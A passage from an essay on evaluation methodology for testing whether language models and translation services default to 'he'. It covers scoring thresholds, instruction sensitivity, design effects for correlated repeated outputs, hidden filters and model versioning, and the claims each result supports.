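A fact counts as recovered if it scores at least 0.72. A fact with a completely wrong value but everything else right scores 0.70, so it narrowly fails. It would pass at 0.65, a threshold that Trukhina and Vashkelis suggest trying. Even at 0.72, a fact that is otherwise right needs a value only about 7% similar to the original. If the rule gives partial credit for shared digits, a budget of €1,500 could count as a correct recovery of €1,200.

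A default is often the right kind of detail with the wrong value, so the tester should score the value separately from the kind. People who didn't write the intermediates should list the details before seeing any outputs. The same labeller should mark the originals and the outputs, to avoid the doubts about labelling that affected the image loops.

Scores for whole texts can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues invented a short debate about spending money on doughnuts. A summary that swapped two speakers' opinions scored 0.72 for similarity, while a fair paraphrase scored 0.62. When they scored each speaker separately, the swapped version scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56.

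### Instructions and the option to leave a detail open

*SemanticZip* instructed the model not to infer unsupported facts. With the ordinary-character code, 97.5% of the facts the model gave were correct by the study's scoring rule, and most of its errors were omissions. This may show that the model is cautious by default, or only that it followed the instruction. If a prompt called for a lively message with names and background, the model would have to invent details.

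Instructions strongly affected what chains of round trips produced, and a single trip is no less sensitive to them. The tester should try at least one plain instruction, such as "write the full message", and one that invites extra detail. If a default appears only with the second, it applies only to requests that invite detail.

The model should also be free to leave the gender open. *Women also Snowboard* (2018), a study of image captions, counted confusing "man" with "woman" as an error but accepted neutral words. The tester can record "he", "she" and "open" separately, then repeat the test with a prompt that requires a gender. Suppose a model picks "he" 90% of the time when it has to choose, but leaves the gender open 85% of the time when it can. Reporting only the 90% would overstate how often the model ordinarily writes "he".

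In *Beyond the Name*, models often guessed a specific group from very faint cues even when they could abstain.

### Why repeated outputs are not independent

Treude and Hata collected 5,600 outputs from only 56 sentences. If DeepL turns "she tests" into "he tests" in one run, it will probably do so in the next, so the second output adds little information.

To see how little, score each output as 1 for "he" and 0 for anything else. Let σ² be the variance of one output, m the number of repeats per sentence, and ρ the correlation between two outputs from the same sentence. The sum of the m outputs contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the sentence's average:

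[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent outputs, the variance would be σ² / m. The factor in the last bracket is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With 100 repeats and a correlation of 0.3, it is

1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7

and 5,600 / 30.7 ≈ 182. The 5,600 outputs carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. If 80% of them contain "he", the standard error is 3.0 percentage points instead of 0.5.

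More repeats hardly help, because no sentence can be worth more than 1/ρ independent outputs, or 3.3 in this case. More sentences help a great deal:

| Sentences | Repeats of each | Total outputs | Equivalent independent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1 | 56 | 56 |
| 56 | 10 | 560 | 151 |
| 56 | 100 | 5,600 | 182 |
| 56 | 1,000 | 56,000 | 186 |
| 560 | 10 | 5,600 | 1,514 |

The example correlation of 0.3 is realistic. The counts that Treude and Hata published for each sentence imply a correlation of about 0.22, so their outputs carry about as much information as 240 independent ones. As an estimate for software tasks in general, their 80% has a 95% interval of roughly 75% to 85%, instead of the 79% to 81% that independent outputs would give. This treats the 56 tasks as a random sample. For a claim about those 56 sentences alone, the differences between them don't add uncertainty. The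 shuffled lists create a further dependence, since all the sentences in a list share a context.

Other studies report similar or higher correlations. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had models judge each item ten times. On the main set of items, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

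*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the repeats for each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. In the example with 200 messages, the "she" and "he" versions of each message are grouped together, so there are 200 averages. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that account for this kind of grouping, and a set of 56 sentences only just meets it.

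To compare two models, Miller subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, then averages the differences. This removes much of the variation between questions. A crossed design makes it possible because every expanding model sees every summary. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If the model's probabilities of "he" are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across sentences, a temperature of zero makes it always pick the likelier pronoun, which turns every average into 0 or 1 and triples the variance between sentences.

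### Hidden filters and changing versions

A commercial service may surround its language model with hidden instructions, filters and other software, so outsiders can't tell which part of the system produced a behaviour. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "credit assignment problem". For example, a filter might replace "he" with "they" and make the model look gender-neutral. Some of DeepL's "he/she" outputs may come from a similar rule.

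The system behind a name can also change. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) contrasts "gpt-4o", a name that a provider can point to a newer version, with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which identifies a fixed one. Results can also differ between a model's website and its API, the interface for programs. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that the average score Grok 4 gave in response to one prompt about pseudo-science rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks on its website but stayed at about 25 through the API.

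Testers should therefore record the exact version, the date, the means of access and all the settings, and keep the raw outputs. DeepL's apparent change in 2023 was probably a counting error, which readers can detect only because the earlier counts are public. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids most of these problems, but it may not be the system people use.

### What each result allows a tester to claim

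The table lists claims from weakest to strongest. Each row requires the evidence in all the rows above it as well.

| Result | What the tester can say |
|---|---|
| Most outputs contain "he", with an error margin that allows for repeats | "This pipeline outputs 'he' for most messages like these." |
| The result holds with summaries by people and by other models, and capable judges can't guess the original pronoun | "The expanding step supplies 'he'." |
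| "He" nearly disappears when the summary says "a woman", and the model is a known version with no hidden filters | "This model supplies 'he' when the gender is missing." |
| The result holds across instructions, and when the model may leave the gender open | "This model defaults to 'he' in messages about work." |
| The result predicts what the model does in different tasks where "he" can't be generic | "This model assumes that the person is a man." |

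When a check fails, the results may still support a different claim. If "he" appears only with model A's summaries, the finding is about how A summarises. If the judges can guess the pronoun, the finding is about how the expanding model responds to cues. If "he" persists after the summary says "a woman", the model makes gender errors. If "he" appears only when the prompt demands a gender, the model prefers "he" when forced to choose.

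The claim that a model assumes something is much harder to support than the others, because it attributes the outputs to a belief or something like one. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares this with research on working memory, where psychologists needed many publications over several years to establish that a hidden trait caused the test results. One round-trip study can't establish this, however good its controls. Chains have the same limit, since even a chain that passes the seed test may not have recovered a prior.

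By these standards, the software-engineering test supports the claim that DeepL supplied "he" when translating from Finnish to English for most of the 56 tasks in early 2023. The Finnish pronoun doesn't mark gender, so it could not have preserved the original "she". But Treude and Hata did not run the same tasks with the engineer's gender kept in the Finnish, and nobody outside DeepL knows what rules it applied. Their results therefore describe DeepL's service, not what the language model inside it would do alone.
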